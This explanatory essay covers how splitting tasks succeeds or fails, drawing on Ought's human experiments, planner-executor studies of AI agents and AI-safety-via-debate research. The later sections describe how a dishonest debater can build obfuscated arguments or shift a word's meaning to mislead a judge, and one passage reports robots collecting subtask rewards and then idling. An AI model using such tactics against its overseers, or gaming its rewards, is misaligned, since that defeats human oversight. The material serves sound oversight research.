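Some of the disagreement came from how little a judge could see. One false claim described the characters in a film as high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could fit teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. But the clues were scattered through the review, and nobody could fit them into a 200-character rebuttal. A judge who saw only the quotations might reasonably have given the claim more than a 60% chance of being true, while someone who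 had read the review would have given it less than 10%.

Another case shows a decomposition error quite clearly. The main claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world although China had banned the film. The four subclaims were, in effect, that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese communism, described the political reaction to it, and was excited that the film was spreading. The reviewer was actually excited about the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history, so the main claim was false. All four subclaims could still be true, and they look like a good argument, but none of them established that the politics was what excited the reviewer.

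The judges of the individual subclaims could not have noticed this. Ought had other judges look at the main claim and the subclaims together and say how likely the main claim was, assuming that every subclaim was true. This is very close to asking whether the split is sound, but these judges overlooked the gap. The second expert could not point it out either, because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation could show that a piece of evidence was missing.

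Both the split and the judge were at fault here. Once somebody has the job of checking the split, a decomposition error gets through only if that person also makes an execution error. Anyone tallying failures under a single cause each would have to choose between the two arbitrarily.

### Was the top-level split the main limit?

Ought reviewed the 9 false claims that the procedure accepted and the 12 true claims that it rejected under the rule that gave 59% accuracy. For each failure, it listed everything that seemed to have contributed substantially, so one failure could have several causes.

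Mistakes by the people who built the arguments contributed to 8 of the 12 rejections. This is the strongest result in any of these experiments for the view that the split matters most. Three of the 8 clearly involved the division of the argument, because the intermediate claims were more specific than necessary and a judge could reject a subclaim even though the main claim was true. In another three, the expert had not supplied clear enough evidence. The remaining two had ambiguous or badly defined claims, which is as much a problem with the question as with how it was divided.

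The same 12 cases also had other causes. In 6 of them, the evidence in the review was too indirect to convey in a small argument. For example, a reviewer may make a film sound wonderful over two paragraphs without ever saying that it is. A larger tree might have helped, or separate quotations may be unable to convey that impression. In 5 cases, it was doubtful whether the main claim was true.

Ought mostly attributed the 9 false claims that got through to the judges' task. In 8 cases the judges failed to notice missing evidence, and in 8 (largely the same ones) a single step was too complicated. An overcomplicated step does not make the split unsound, because a perfect judge would have handled it. It could still count as a fault in the split, since the planner should have divided the step further for the judges who were available.

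None of these results isolates the effect of the top-level split. Ought did not sort the mistakes by level, and people assigned the causes after learning how each case had turned out. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the two versions with quotations, which had the same main claims. They differed in how far the experts divided an argument, but comparing them doesn't show how well the experts divided it. The difference in results, 65% against 69%, was too small to support a conclusion, and some judges of the longer version also had more text to read.

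A better test would have several people each split the same 50 questions into subtasks, and would randomly assign solvers from one pool to all the splits. If success varied a lot between splits of the same question and little between groups of solvers, the split would be the main limit, while the reverse would suggest that the solvers were. To find out whether the first split matters more than later ones, the experimenters would then change only the first split and have the same people make all the later ones.

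The 2020 data would have allowed an easier check, because the experts had recorded how likely they thought each claim and subclaim was to be true. Ought could have counted the false main claims whose subclaims were all true, and compared that number with the number that had at least one false subclaim. The first number would show how often a case rested on a bad inference from true subclaims, but the report does not include it.

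In the earlier experiments, a bad split is only one of several possible causes of failure. Relay had a persistent bug and players who ran out of time, Mosaic's sessions ended before most questions were finished, and factored evaluation suffered from weak questions, huge trees and careless mistakes. Bad splits may well have caused many of these problems. For example, a poor choice of subquestions can make a tree much larger than it needs to be. But Ought's reports are also consistent with the splits being adequate and people simply needing more time.

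The January 2020 report is the last report on human experiments with factored cognition in *Updates*, Ought's list of its posts. Ought then worked on forecasting, tools for decomposing tasks with language models, and Elicit, an AI research assistant that later became a separate company.

### The dispute over what the experiments meant

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the failures had been predictable. In his view, anyone who has worked at a technology company with more than a dozen employees knows that people are bad at dividing intellectual work, and the proponents of factored cognition had overlooked plenty of everyday evidence. He called his argument a rant and said his considered opinion was kinder.

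One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the deal is supposed to achieve, and a lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expected an owner with legal training to write a much better contract than the two of them could together. Businesses have had good reason to solve this problem for centuries, but he saw no general solution. The example is plausible, but he offered no measurements. It also compares the pair with a person who has both kinds of knowledge, and where no such person exists, the owner and the lawyer still have to divide the work.

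A Relay participant told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless and that players kept repeating each other's work until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. That matches Shah's guess from before the experiment. On one problem, though, players quickly built on earlier players' work and found the right answer in three turns. The organisers concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in a relay than alone. They had not made a rigorous comparison, and they thought practice might help.

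Wentworth doubted that people could divide the whole of alignment into small pieces without losing a crucial consideration somewhere. A single subproblem that didn't divide well would be enough to spoil the result. Large companies do accomplish things that no individual could, and Wentworth agreed that some problems, such as those on an assembly line, divide well. But companies also have other advantages, since 100 people have 100 times as many hours as one person, and a company can let one employee do a large, difficult piece alone.

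This is a serious objection to a scheme that gives every solver 10 or 15 minutes. It is weaker if the planner can give a difficult subproblem whole to one solver for a month. But the planner then has to recognise which subproblems to leave whole, and may not notice a mistake, for the same reasons that other bad splits are hard to notice.

Shah replied that AI systems would differ from human bureaucracies. People in a bureaucracy often do not share its goals, whereas one could hope to train an AI system that just tries to do its task. Copies of one system only have to work out once how to cooperate, while a human organisation has to train every new employee. Repeated amplification can also exceed the size of any organisation. If each agent asks two subquestions, 100 rounds approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰. Shah added later that governments and the public impose rules on large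 organisations that would probably not apply to a group of AI agents.

Wentworth found the point about shared methods convincing, but thought it should then be central to the proposals and that people should test it with human participants immediately. He was not persuaded by the argument from size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also doubted that imitations of people would lack the habits that cause trouble in real offices.

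If every copy divides problems in the same way, improvements to the method benefit every tree. But a flaw in the method also affects every tree, which neither of them discussed. In a company, two departments that use different methods may at least get different answers and wonder why.

Wei Dai, who was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, questioned whether evidence from companies applied to it. Economists mostly attribute inefficiency in organisations to their members' different interests. In their models, most of this inefficiency would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing. HCH consists of copies of one person, so it might avoid many of the problems that companies have.

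Wentworth answered from his experience of start-ups with about 20 people, who mostly wanted the same thing but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thought the harder problem was that people don't know what their colleagues know or how much a request will burden them. Another participant in the discussion described a shared house whose residents trusted each other completely but spent hours every week during the pandemic negotiating which activities were safe enough. They saved most of that time by agreeing that anyone could do anything, at a price of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus.

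Dai accepted that finding out such things takes work, but suggested that this need not matter much in a tree with unlimited free labour. That is right if the added solvers can get the missing information, but solvers who see only what the others saw will not reveal a bad split. Shared goals do not help either. The AI agents that failed to combine their facts about the bridge and the dam had no conflicting interests.

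Wentworth also described how the tree itself might corrupt an answer. Suppose a solver near the bottom ignores its question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next solver passes it up, whether or not it is true. In a very large tree, there are many such messages, and the one that reaches the root may be the most persuasive. This resembles the attacks that Christiano hoped to prevent, but nobody in the tree has to intend any harm. The process starts with an execution error, and solvers then pass up the errors they find convincing. Wentworth thought regular contact with real experiments would make him more optimistic, since a claim would then need more than persuasiveness to survive.

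The comment most relevant to splitting tasks came from an engineer who had worked on many teams that designed complicated devices. The engineer wrote that a team of ten can design a better device than any member could alone, because they constantly explain things to each other until their understanding of the project overlaps heavily. Replacing them with 100 people who each spend a tenth of the time would, in the engineer's view, ruin the project, because nobody would understand the task well enough to notice that somebody had divided it badly.

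The engineer gave two examples of why this matters. The best way to fix a problem with a laser is sometimes to change an algorithm, and a problem with a programmable chip sometimes disappears when someone realises that the customer's requirements differ slightly from what everyone had assumed. A specialist who sees only the laser can work on it for months, and may even fix it, without learning that a small change elsewhere would have made the work unnecessary. Simon thought people tend to overlook such links between details in different parts.

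This is one person's experience, not a measurement, but it carries over to AI agents better than most of Ought's results. The time limits and slow reading that held back the players in Relay and Mosaic were specific to people. An AI agent can read ten pages of notes in seconds. If AI agents designed the device, the laser would still depend on the algorithm, and an agent with only the laser's specifications would have no more reason than a human specialist to suggest changing it.

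## In AI agent systems, does the split or the subtask work limit results?

Researchers can run a cleaner comparison with AI agents than Ought could with people, because they can swap one model for another and leave everything else the same. Many agent systems have a planner model that splits the task and an executor model that carries out the subtasks. Researchers can find out which one limits results by testing a weak and a strong model in each role, running all four combinations on the same tasks, and comparing the success rates.

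Suppose a weak planner and a weak executor together succeed on 30% of tasks. If a strong planner raises this to 60% with either executor, and a strong executor adds nothing with either planner, then planning is the limit. If the pattern is reversed, execution is the limit. The two upgrades might also help little separately but a lot together, in which case neither planning nor execution alone is the limit. A study that tests a strong planner only with a weak executor can miss this, because a weak executor may fail even with a perfect plan.

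A large gain from a better planner does not prove that the weaker planner's splits were unsound, because the better planner may divide the task in the same way and write clearer instructions.

### Swapping planners and executors

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to this test. It used 84 everyday tasks in simulated versions of a bank, a travel service, the chat program Slack, and an office email and calendar system. In one task, a user asks for the guest rating of a Paris hotel and, if it is above 4, a room there from 11 to 15 January. The planner can look at the state of the simulation but cannot act. It writes a list of steps, each naming a software tool and the values to enter, and the executor carries them out. The planner can then look again and revise the plan. Dong and colleagues ran each combination of planner and executor models five times, and for three pairs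 of models they tried all four combinations.

| Weaker and stronger model | Both weak | Better planner only | Better executor only | Both better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini | 57.7% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.6% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 76.2% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 79.0% |

Dong and colleagues concluded that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor, and that a stronger executor cannot make up for a weak planner. The GPT results fit this well. The better planner added 14 points with the weak executor and 22 with the strong one. The better executor added nothing with the good planner and, for unclear reasons, lowered the results by 9 points with the weak one.

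In the Gemini results, by contrast, the better planner alone added 11 points and the better executor alone added 4, but together they added 35. If success were the planner's chance of being right multiplied by the executor's, the two upgrades together would have reached only about 47%. With the better planner in place, the better executor added 24 points. A strong planner could not make up for a weak executor either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an even stronger planner, succeeded only 49% of the time with the weak executor, compared with 69% when Gemini 2.5 Flash executed its plans.

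With the DeepSeek models, all four results are within 4 points of each other, not much more than the variation between runs. For one of the three model pairs, therefore, PEAR supports the claim that planning limits results.

Even for the GPT models, improving the planner soon stopped helping. With GPT-5-nano as the executor, replacing GPT-5-mini with the full GPT-5 as the planner left the success rate at about 72%. In a separate experiment, Dong and colleagues allowed more rounds of planning and execution. The GPT pairs gained 10 to 16 points, about as much as the better planner had added before. The DeepSeek pairs gained 5 to 7 points, while the Gemini pairs lost between 1 and 9.

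The extra rounds helped the GPT pairs only if the planner had a memory of the earlier ones. When GPT-5 planned and GPT-5-mini executed, the pair succeeded 70% of the time if neither had a memory and 87% if only the planner did. A good planner may therefore help partly by changing a plan that is not working, which would make the first split less important.

Two features of PEAR's design make the planner look more important than it might be in other systems. The prompt requires the executor to follow the steps exactly in order, skip nothing and use no knowledge of its own, so an executor that noticed a bad plan could do little about it. The planner also decides many details that another system might leave to the executor. If the planner gives the wrong date for a hotel booking, the executor books the wrong nights. Strictly speaking, this error makes the split unsound, even though the planner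 may have divided the task well.

### Upgrading one part at a time

In *When Robots Do the Chores*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated household robot whose software plans at two levels. The high-level planner divides an instruction into goals and records which ones must come first. The low-level planner takes one goal, works out which objects the robot has to find and where to look for them, and writes a list of smaller steps. An executor turns each step into calls to ready-made functions for moving around and handling objects. A critic monitors all three and can send work back. Each job has nine goals on average, and a person controlling the robot usually needs more than 500 actions to finish it.

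Zhu and colleagues started with a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in every role. They then replaced it in one role at a time with Qwen3-VL-32B, which has about four times as many parameters, and measured the share of objects that ended up in the right place and state.

| Role with the larger model | Goal completion |
| --- | --- |
| None | 24.5% |
| High-level planner | 26.3% |
| Executor | 27.1% |
| Critic | 28.5% |
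| Low-level planner | 42.8% |
| All | 51.2% |

Improving the top-level split or the executor made almost no difference. The low-level planner alone accounted for 18 of the 27 points. That planner also splits tasks, so the result supports the view that planning matters but counts against the view that the top-level split matters most. The four separate gains add up to the gain from upgrading everything, so, unlike in the Gemini case, there is no sign that two parts had to improve together.

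The robot did need its high-level planner. When Zhu and colleagues removed it from the version with the larger model, goal completion fell from 51.2% to 32.6%. But the small model could do this job nearly as well as the large one, probably because the instructions made it easy. One of them asks the robot to prepare a study by putting a laptop and a mug of writing utensils on the desk, bringing coffee and turning on the lamp, which is already close to a list of goals. The top-level split may matter more for a second set of shorter instructions, where the robot had to work out more of the goals itself and performance dropped substantially.

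Experiments that change one part of a system are better evidence of what limits it than a tally of errors. A language model attributed 46% of the robot's failures to execution, 28% to task planning and 26% to perception or memory, yet a better executor added less than 3 points. Some failures may appear during execution because the low-level planner wrote a poor step, and a larger model does not necessarily avoid a smaller one's mistakes.

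Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Minitap, their system for operating Android phones (*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*). Its planner divides a request into ordered subgoals. A decision agent looks at the screen and chooses the next actions, and an executor turns them into taps and typing. On 90 tasks, each attempted twice, the system succeeded 78.9% of the time with a leading model in every role, and 79.4% with a small model in every role except the decision agent. A much weaker planner therefore did no measurable harm. When the decision agent also used a small model, success fell to 10.0%.

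As with the robot, splitting the task helped, though it hardly mattered which model made the split. When Favreau and colleagues replaced the team with one agent that did everything, success fell by 26 points.

This comparison does not test all four combinations because it leaves out a strong planner with a weak decision agent. The system can also recover from a bad plan. The planner runs again when a subgoal fails. Before the system finishes, the decision agent's model checks the phone's state against every requirement in the user's request and can trigger a new plan up to twice. A weak planner may do well partly because a strong model catches its omissions. However, removing this final check lowered success by only about 3 points, which is within the margin of error.

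### Splits that a robot learns from

*StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) used splits to train robots in simulated kitchens. A language model divides each of 16 tasks into subtasks that a program can check, such as putting the chicken in the bowl. During training, the robot earns a reward for each subtask it completes, if it has already completed those that must come first. After training, it gets only the original instruction, not the list of subtasks.

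The trained robot succeeded 49.1% of the time when Claude Opus 4.8 made the splits and 45.7% when the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B made them. A robot rewarded only for finishing the whole task succeeded 40.2% of the time, so the weaker model's splits still provided about 60% of the stronger model's benefit. Using the weaker model's splits reduced success most on the longest tasks, from 37.6% to 31.2%. On medium-length tasks, its splits did slightly better.

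A gap of 3.4 points is small enough that another round of training might change it noticeably. Yin and colleagues also used the same robot model with both sets of splits, so their comparison shows that the split made some difference but not whether it mattered more than the robot's ability.

How finely the model split each task affected success more than which model did the splitting. Success peaked at 50.4% with an average of five subtasks per task. With 52, it fell to 37.6%, which is worse than with no split. At that level of detail, the robot earns rewards for bringing its gripper slightly closer to the chicken. Yin and colleagues traced part of the decline to rewards that arrived before a movement was complete, and part to the growing total reward a robot could earn without finishing the task.

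Some robots were rewarded for subtasks that measured progress towards making a meal. They learned to collect those rewards and then stand idle until time ran out, leaving the meal unfinished. This is the same kind of decomposition error as judging a transit design by a passenger survey.

### Why the answers differ

These studies use the word "planner" for different jobs. PEAR's planner chooses the tools and fills in the values. In the household robot, the low-level planner does most of the comparable work, and in the phone system the decision agent does it. In all three systems, the biggest gains came from improving the model that decides on concrete actions, whether or not it was called the planner. That would explain why a weak planner hurt results so much in PEAR and not at all in the phone system. But none of the studies was designed to test this explanation, and the DeepSeek results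 do not fit it.

The systems also differ in what happens after a bad plan. PEAR's executor has to follow it, but the robot has a critic and the phone system checks its work against the request. A mistake in the first split does less harm if a component with the full request can still fix it.

Swapping two models reveals a limit only if one of them is better at the job in question. If both models can divide a phone task into steps, or neither can, the swap will show no effect, even though the task needs dividing. The results therefore apply to the particular models and tasks tested, and most of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

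All of the tasks also have fairly obvious splits. Most people could list the steps for booking a hotel or storing leftovers, and a program can check whether the job was done. These experiments give little evidence of how well the same models would divide a research question that nobody has answered.

### A million steps with a sound split

If people know that a split is sound, any failure must come from execution. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) studied such a case, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks.

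Meyerson and colleagues made each move a separate subtask for GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model. The prompt contained the positions of the disks, the previous move and this procedure:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

The model answered with the next move and the new positions, which went into the next prompt. The researchers therefore supplied both the split and the method for solving each subtask. With 20 disks, correctly following the procedure always solves the puzzle, so the split is sound.

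A sound split is not enough. Meyerson and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues in which models failed at long tasks despite having a correct plan. In Meyerson's task, a single mistake among a million moves would ruin the result, and a model that is right 99% of the time makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. Meyerson's team therefore had the model answer each subtask repeatedly until one answer led every other by k votes.

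Suppose there are only two candidate answers and each vote is independently right with probability p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes throughout gives a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair of sequences, so the right answer is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely to win as the wrong one, and

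P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps. The puzzle has more steps than that, so the chance of getting all of them right is only about 34%. With k = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, and the chance of a perfect solution rises to about 99%. At this accuracy, a task 100 times as long would need a lead only about one vote larger.

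GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was closer to one in 1,000 than one in 100, so Meyerson and colleagues could use k = 3. The system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

Small subtasks make this kind of voting practical. When a solver makes many moves at once, its answer is useful only if nearly the whole sequence is right, which becomes unlikely as the sequence gets longer. With 99% accuracy per move, getting a usable vote takes about 2.7 times as much computation per move when each solver makes 100 moves as when each makes one, and about 23,000 times as much when each makes 1,000.

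The formula assumes errors are independent, but a few were not. One step needed 18 votes because the model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of a stack. The researchers reduced such repeated errors by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning.

Voting on the moves cannot correct the procedure, which works only for an even number of disks. With three disks, it moves the smallest disk to the middle peg, the second disk to the third peg and the smallest on top of it. The largest disk then goes to the middle peg and the other two follow, so seven correct applications leave the whole stack on the wrong peg. With 21 disks, the same would happen after 2,097,151. As the earlier ceiling implies, a larger k would make this outcome more certain.

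A solver could in principle have noticed the problem, because the prompt gave the goal of the puzzle and a correct solution for three disks, in which the smallest disk moves anticlockwise. But each solver's job was to apply the procedure, and a solver that did so was answering its subtask correctly. The mistake would also be easy for a planner to make. According to Meyerson and colleagues, this is the procedure that models most often suggest when they aren't given a strategy.

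Voting can help with the split if the voters compare different splits. In a smaller experiment on multiplying large numbers, Meyerson and colleagues had models propose ways to break each problem into two simpler ones, and other models voted on the proposals. With enough votes at each stage, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The system also used votes on the answers, so these results do not show how much the votes on the splits contributed.

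Such votes help only if the voters tend to pick the better split. If each voter has a 40% chance of picking the better of two splits, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing the better one to 23%. Copies of one model may well tend to vote for the same bad split.

### Faults that pass through unnoticed

In the Towers of Hanoi system, each solver started from the positions that the previous one had reported. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how faults affect a chain like this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a series of calculations, each using the result of the one before, and the researchers changed the prompts to simulate faults in a team of agents.

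When a tool failed, the model did the calculation by hand and always reached the right final answer. When the instructions for a step were ambiguous, it was right 30% of the time. It was wrong in all 30 attempts for each of the other three faults: corrupted information, conflicting answers from other agents, and a step taken too early. Retrying did not help because the fault remained.

The researchers then presented the same calculations as the stages of a loan application. The model now recovered from 70% of the tool failures and answered correctly in 40% of the ambiguous cases, but still never recovered from the other three faults.

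A tool failure is easy to notice because it produces an error message, whereas a wrong number looks like any other number. Chen and colleagues also gave the model the correct result from the previous step, which it could compare with its input, and permission to fix mistakes. It then recovered from 67% of the less visible faults, compared with 8% when it had only the permission.

None of these faults is exactly a decomposition error, although ambiguous instructions come close. Like them, though, an unsound split does not produce an error message. In the experiment, a hidden fault in the first step spoiled an average of 0.9 later steps in a chain of three and 4.7 in a chain of seven. That increase is partly due to the design, since every step depends on the one before.

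Chen and colleagues compared a model's splits with known good ones. For 20 calculations of the form (a + b) × (c − d), with various operations, the model produced exactly the expected three steps every time. It also got every answer right without splitting the problem, so better splits could not have improved the results. To measure how many failures bad splits cause, researchers would need tasks on which the system often fails. They could then replace the planner's splits with sound ones, keep the same solvers, and see how many failures disappear.

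Agents can also misunderstand a task together. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 500 successful debates among agents with 3,211 in which the group reached a wrong answer. The agents held on to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%.

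These agents all debated the whole question, so the figures measure shared misunderstandings, not bad splits. The contrast also comes partly from how the errors are defined. A wrong framing that survives the debate will usually lead to a wrong answer, whereas a reasoning error counts even if another agent corrects it.

Wrong framings were about as common in groups of seven agents as in groups of three, and neither assigned roles nor a hierarchy made a detectable difference. Letting the agents look up documents did reduce wrong framings. It also cut the overall failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

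## Can a reviewer who sees the whole tree find the flaw?

Solvers miss bad splits because they see too little of the tree. A reviewer who sees the root question, all the subtasks, their answers and the rules for combining them could in principle catch any error that shows up somewhere in the tree. But a large tree can have thousands of pieces, and the reviewer may know less about the subject than the models that filled it in.

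Debate is a proposal for reviewing such a tree without reading most of it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two AI systems to argue about a question in short statements, while a human judges which of them gave more true and useful information. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, described it on the podcast AXRP as taking a single path down a tree of subclaims. One debater supports its answer with subclaims, the other attacks the one it thinks is wrong, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. For example, one debater might recommend a holiday destination, the other might object that the traveller's passport won't be ready in time, and the first might reply that a faster passport service costs less than flying somewhere else. The judge then only has to compare two prices.

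The judge never looks at most of the tree. Barnes pointed out that a transcript is convincing only if the judge assumes that every unchallenged claim is right. That assumption is reasonable if the opponent can find any wrong claim and would challenge it. Irving and colleagues showed that ideal debaters could help a judge with limited computing power settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems far too hard for the judge to check directly. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a flaw.

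### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

Real debaters do miss flaws. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems. The debaters knew more physics than the judges, whom the researchers recruited online. Some early judges paid little attention, so later ones had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which made them unlikely to be able to solve the debated problems themselves. One of those problems was about what happens to the water level when icebergs containing different things melt. Others involved a circular train track and a ball on a string.

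The researchers found remedies for several dishonest tactics, including shifting the meaning of a word. In the iceberg debates, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus an air bubble in another. Each part sounded right to a judge who saw only that part. The remedy is to ask what the word means before the debater can know which meaning will help. If the debater is an AI system, researchers can save a copy when it makes a statement and question the copy later. If the debater is a person, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can answer instead.

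They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could defend a false answer with a long argument that had to contain a mistake, although neither debater knew where. The honest debater could only reply that each step had a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest debater could also say about a long argument that was correct.

Suppose an argument depends on 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right. As with the 100 subtasks earlier, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. A judge who checks one step will nearly always find that it is right, whether or not the argument contains a mistake. If the judge checks ten steps and finds no mistake, 90 remain unchecked, and the chance rises only to 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. To be 90% confident in the conclusion, the judge has to check 90 of the 100 steps. If each step were 99.9% likely to be right,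 the judge could be that confident without checking any, but the difference between 99% and 99.9% is hard to detect from a single step.

Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest physics arguments as trees, and each already had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. In the debaters' largest disagreement about a claim at the bottom of a tree, one thought it was roughly 100% likely to be true and the other 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

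A debater can produce obfuscated arguments with a simple method. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, so nothing is wrong with the way the argument is divided. If A is false, the first assertion is false, and if A is true, the second is false. Someone who doesn't know whether A is true cannot tell which. The debater then defends each assertion with another pair, built so that a true assertion rests on two true ones and a false assertion rests on one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and exactly one of them is false. In the informal version for physics, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.

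How often this would happen in practice is uncertain. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had written several such arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a practised debater could produce more, but they had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws.

### The same problem in delegated work

This can happen without dishonesty. Barnes described the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in iterated amplification, which trains a model on answers assembled from its answers to subquestions, as a split that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. The resulting tree can give a wrong answer and still look like a tree with a good split and a right answer. Telling them apart may require unpacking the whole tree.

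For example, suppose a planner wants to know whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. It is the product of two primes, but nobody has published a practical way to find them. Any number that is not prime has a factor (other than 1) no larger than its square root, so the planner divides the range up to the square root into 1,000 intervals and asks one solver per interval whether it contains a factor. If every solver correctly answers "no", the number is prime. But each interval contains more than 10³⁰⁵ numbers, so no solver can search it, and if every solver guesses "no", 999 of the 1,000 will be right. The tree then returns the wrong answer, that RSA-2048 is prime.

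A reviewer with the whole tree would see 1,000 plausible answers and could check none of them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), which uses a similar division, notes that a critic who can't tell which interval is wrong has to go through them all. The reviewer could still use the Miller–Rabin test to learn that something is wrong, because it quickly shows that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But the test does not show which solver made the mistake.

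Technically, this split is sound, and the solver whose interval contains the factor made an execution error. But the planner is to blame for asking questions that nobody could answer when an easy test was available.

One way to expose such questions is to give solvers similar ones with known answers. A critic can multiply two primes it has chosen and ask a fresh copy of the solver whether the product has a factor in an interval that contains one of them. If the copy confidently answers no, it was guessing. But for some problems, such as finding an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a particular output, it can be too hard to make up a realistic question with a known answer. The copy can also answer that it doesn't know, which proves nothing about the original question unless the two questions are about equally hard.

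In a tree, combining the answers can go wrong too. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for a tree with b branches at each of d levels. If each solver at the bottom is right with probability p, and each combination of correct answers is right with probability m, the chance of a correct result is

r(d) = m × r(d − 1)ᵇ, with r(0) = p.

A tree with three branches at each of four levels has 81 solvers and 40 combination steps. If each is right 99% of the time, the final answer is right only about 30% of the time. According to the paper, such a tree stays reliable at any depth only if there is an informative way to check its pieces, but an obfuscated argument consists of pieces that nobody involved can check well.

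### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The two AI systems in the debate are a prover called Alice and an estimator called Bob.

1. Alice states whether the root claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her.
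2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims. She also states whether Bob's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be wrong together.
4. A random draw from these probabilities gives a set of answers, and an agreed rule combines them. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
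5. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and the process repeats with that subclaim and larger rewards.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

In the factor example, Bob knows from the Miller–Rabin test that a factor exists but not where it is. He can say that exactly one interval contains it and that each has a 0.1% chance. Alice would profit from picking the right interval, but she doesn't know it either. Whichever one she picks, Bob's estimate is probably off by only 0.1 percentage points, so she earns almost nothing. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to name the interval.

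Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two bounds on Alice's reward, which together mean that she earns most by answering correctly. If she can answer all the subclaims and her splits are stable, she can nearly always expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, where d is the number of levels and ρ measures how sensitive the splits are to errors. For every Alice, there is also a Bob who limits her average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not enough to solve the problems she can't.

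To define stability, let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let z′ be a random set of answers, each of which is wrong with probability at most ε. A split with recombination rule R is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such z′,

P(R(z′) ≠ R(z)) ≤ ρε.

The errors may overlap or not, in whatever way makes the conclusion wrong most often. Suppose each answer is wrong 1% of the time, and a conclusion needs all 100 of its subclaims. If the errors never overlap, exactly one answer is wrong every time, so the conclusion always fails and ρ is 100. Suppose instead the conclusion is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. At least 17 answers must be wrong at once to reverse it, which can happen at most about 4% of the time, so ρ is about 4.

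Only Alice's guarantee needs stability. If her argument is correct but unstable, she may lose, so the protocol rejects arguments like the one with 100 steps whether or not they contain a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to risk rejecting correct arguments rather than accepting flawed ones. Their bound on Bob's size contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. They proved only that a suitable Bob exists, and because their method of constructing him uses the correct answers, nobody can run it and training would have to find him some other way. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors later corrected it.

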